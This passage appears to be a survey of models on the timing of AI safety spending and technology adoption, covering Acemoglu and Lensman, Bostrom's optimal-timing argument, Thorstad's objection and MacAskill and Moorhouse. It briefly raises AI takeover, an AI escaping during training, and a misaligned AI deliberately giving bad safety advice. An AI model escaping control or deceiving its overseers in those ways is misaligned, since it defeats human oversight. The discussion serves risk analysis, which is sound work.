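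Forethought also estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if advanced AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival could leave a handful of people with most of the power. On that estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case would do as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 case. Researchers who can start at once may manage the larger cut, but funders probably cannot, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or so on organisations that do not exist yet.

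This division of labour is sensible and does not depend much on the exact percentages, which rest partly on political judgements. For example, Forethought rates the 2045 future lower mainly because it expects China and other authoritarian states to have more influence by then.

Funders can also keep some money back. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist who may hear a "fire alarm", a clear sign that very capable AI is about to arrive, and would then spend all the remaining money. Even with that option, the paper concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. Money kept for an alarm is of little use if there are no trained people to hire when it sounds.

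### Adopting a technology while learning about it

The models so far concern people who work on safety. Economists have studied the related question of how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.

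Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, which here means that it proves to have many harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers harm in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. In the main version, the harm to a sector is at least as large as its output from the new technology.

People learn by waiting. If the initial chance of a disaster is μ₀, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate λ per year, then after *t* quiet years the chance that one is still to come is

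μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain is larger than the expected loss from an irreversible disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do little harm switch first, and the most dangerous ones last.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the chance of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Their formula gives these results for a new technology that grows by 2.6% or 3.8%:

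| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should be very slow at first and speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The surprising result is that the better technology should usually spread more slowly. Its power grows faster, so a disaster would do more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a few years' delay at the start costs relatively little. (If the harm would be smaller than the benefit, this result reverses, and a faster-growing technology should spread faster.)

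Private firms would switch to the new technology too early, because each bears only part of the harm it causes. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that damages a democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a cruder rule can also help: governments keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until they are more confident that it is safe.

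The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about the technology at the same speed however little they use it. This leaves out the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that many harms show up only in use. If people learn mostly by using a technology, keeping it out of nearly every sector for 20 years would teach them very little, and the lack of harm in those years would be poor evidence of safety. It would then make sense to adopt it early in a few places where a mistake is easy to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and leave such experiments to future work.

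Their example also describes a disaster that people survive and can partly undo. The case for caution should be stronger if the worst outcome is extinction, but slow adoption by customers does not protect against an AI system that escapes during training.

### The cost of delay

People go without a technology's benefits while they wait for it. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, a blog post based on a university lecture, argues that failing to innovate can itself be irresponsible. Its example is the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. By one estimate, more than half the world's population would starve without it. The same chemistry supplied explosives, so a cautious government could have found good reasons to hold the process back.

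Bostrom has made the fullest argument of this kind for AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. If the death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Bostrom takes 40 years as the average life expectancy remaining to people alive today. If launching a superintelligence carried a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it would raise life expectancy whenever

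(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, whenever x is below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The comparison with surgery is also less natural than it sounds, because Bostrom's heart patient has months to live, whereas the average person has decades. Few healthy 30-year-olds would accept an operation with a 97% death rate, whatever the benefit to survivors.

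Bostrom also asks how long people should wait to launch AI if it is getting safer. Waiting reduces the risk of the launch, but some people die in the meantime. In most of his cases, the best delay is under ten years. The delay is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small. It is also short if safety hardly improves, because waiting gains little. Bostrom often favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full use, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

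The best delay changes greatly with what one counts as the cost of waiting. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. After one year the risk is 16%, so the chance of success has risen from 80% to 84%, a proportional gain of 5%. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as this gain is larger than the yearly loss:

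| What the loss from waiting represents | Yearly loss | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| A constant death rate that gives a life expectancy of 40 years | 2.5% | 3 years |
| The share of the world's population that actually dies each year | about 0.75% | 8 years |
| Existential risk from everything except AI, from Ord's estimates | about 0.07% | 19 years |

The inputs are invented, apart from the losses in the last two rows, but the results show that someone who cares only about people now alive should launch much sooner than someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a less extreme conclusion than Bostrom's 97%. It finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to live longer would accept higher risks.

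Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In his preface to the online version, he writes that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but set it aside for length. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it anyway to argue for going faster. The reply was that the paper's moral stance may be one part of a more plausible view. But the stance leaves out the fact that many people alive today care about their grandchildren and humanity's survival as well as the length of their own lives.

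If superintelligence could cure ageing, a permanent ban would lead to billions of avoidable deaths. But in Bostrom's own model, a delay of a few years is often best when it would make AI substantially safer.

### What protection is worth

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute estimated that insurance against technological catastrophe would be worth at least $200 billion a year. The calculation used world output of $70 trillion a year, with no growth, and a discount rate of 3%, which means that each year's output counts for about 3% less than the previous year's. It runs as follows:

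- All future output is worth $70 trillion / 0.03, or about $2,333 trillion today.
- A 10% risk of catastrophe, spread evenly over a century, is 0.1% a year.
- A catastrophe destroys a tenth of the total value.
- The expected loss is $2,333 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1, or about $233 billion a year.

The institute rounded the first figure down to $2,000 trillion, which gives $200 billion. The arithmetic is sound, and $200 billion is only about 0.3% of world output. But the 10% comes from the participants in the 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were not a neutral sample. With a risk of 1% a century, the answer drops to $23 billion. If output grew by 2% a year, the original answer would rise to about $700 billion.

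"Insurance" is also a misleading word for the $200 billion, which is what it would be worth paying each year to remove the risk completely. No such insurance is available. A programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worth about $2 billion a year, so a government cannot use the calculation to decide how much to spend unless it also knows how well the available measures work.

A great advantage of the estimate is that it hardly depends on the distant future. At a discount rate of 3%, about 95% of the total value falls within the next hundred years. Many philosophers who worry about existential risk instead give future lives as much weight as present ones and conclude that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable.

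#### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this conclusion conflicts with the belief that existential risk is high. Suppose every century of human life is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future, counting only centuries that people survive, is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries.

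Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth this century plus the future after it, which is v + V = v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The gain therefore doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century's value, because the next century would be just as dangerous.

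Thorstad shows that some obvious replies don't help much. If each century is worth more than the last by the same amount, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. If the cut applied to every future century as well as this one, it would be worth about 0.56 of a century.

A better reply is that the risk may fall later. Humanity may be passing through what its defenders call a time of perils, with dangerous new technologies and little experience of managing them. If it gets through, it may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from a starting level of 20%, for dangerous periods of different lengths:

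| Length of the dangerous period | Gain if later risk is 1% per century | Gain if later risk is 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low, and Thorstad doubts both. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology might make the future worse. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to justify expecting such a large fall in risk. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend much more on safety, but Thorstad answers that Aschenbrenner models the danger as coming from consumption, when it comes mainly from technology.

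He sets aside an argument that is very important here, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. A well-behaved superintelligence might help to stop wars, detect engineered diseases and control other new technologies. Someone who believes this has a reason to expect risk to fall sharply within a century or so. But they also have to believe that one technology is both the greatest danger and the best protection, and that the protection would last for hundreds of centuries. That is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

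Even if Thorstad is right, early work can still be well worth paying for. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 19% would be worth a twentieth of the total value of a century of human life, which is far more than most public programmes achieve. His result counts against the claim that preventing extinction vastly outweighs every other good cause. It is also a reason to prefer measures that keep working, because in his simple model, removing the risk for five centuries is worth five times as much as removing it for one.

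### What cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If so, a treaty that normally takes ten years to negotiate would be out of date before anyone signed it. The same AI could also help people solve the problems it creates, so some preparations can wait until it is available, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that others need to start before then.

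Work can safely wait if nobody needs the result before the help arrives, if delay closes off no options, and if the job would not take years even with excellent advice. Sorting some examples this way gives:

| Preparation | Can it wait? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether AI systems have the wrong values | No | People must be able to trust the systems before relying on their help |
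| Explaining the risks to officials and the public | No | They will have no time to learn in a crisis |
| Setting up inspectors and independent auditors | No | Hiring, training and agreeing on powers take years |
| Deciding whether to publish a dangerous model's weights | Only until publication | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Writing detailed rules for abilities that no system has yet | Mostly | The details would probably be wrong |
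| Solving technical problems that arise only with far more advanced AI | Often | Better tools may make the work easier |

The problem in the first row limits how much people can leave to AI, because a system with the wrong values may give bad advice on how to make AI safe, perhaps deliberately. People who wait are also assuming that there will be a period when AI is capable enough to help but still too weak to do permanent harm. Nobody knows how long that period will be, or whether developers will spend it on safety.

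The version of the paper published by Forethought recommends raising awareness now, so that decision-makers need less time to catch up when it matters. This is the kind of general work Ord thought people should do early. This version also recommends starting early on institutions for quite new subjects, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in outer space.

Detailed laws on the subjects of the last two recommendations would probably be premature, but agreement may be easier while nobody has much to lose. Countries that do not yet know which of them will reach an asteroid first have some reason to accept fair rules for sharing it, and the country that got there first would have much less reason to. Countries could agree now on the principle and a procedure for revising it, and leave the details to people who know what the technology can do.
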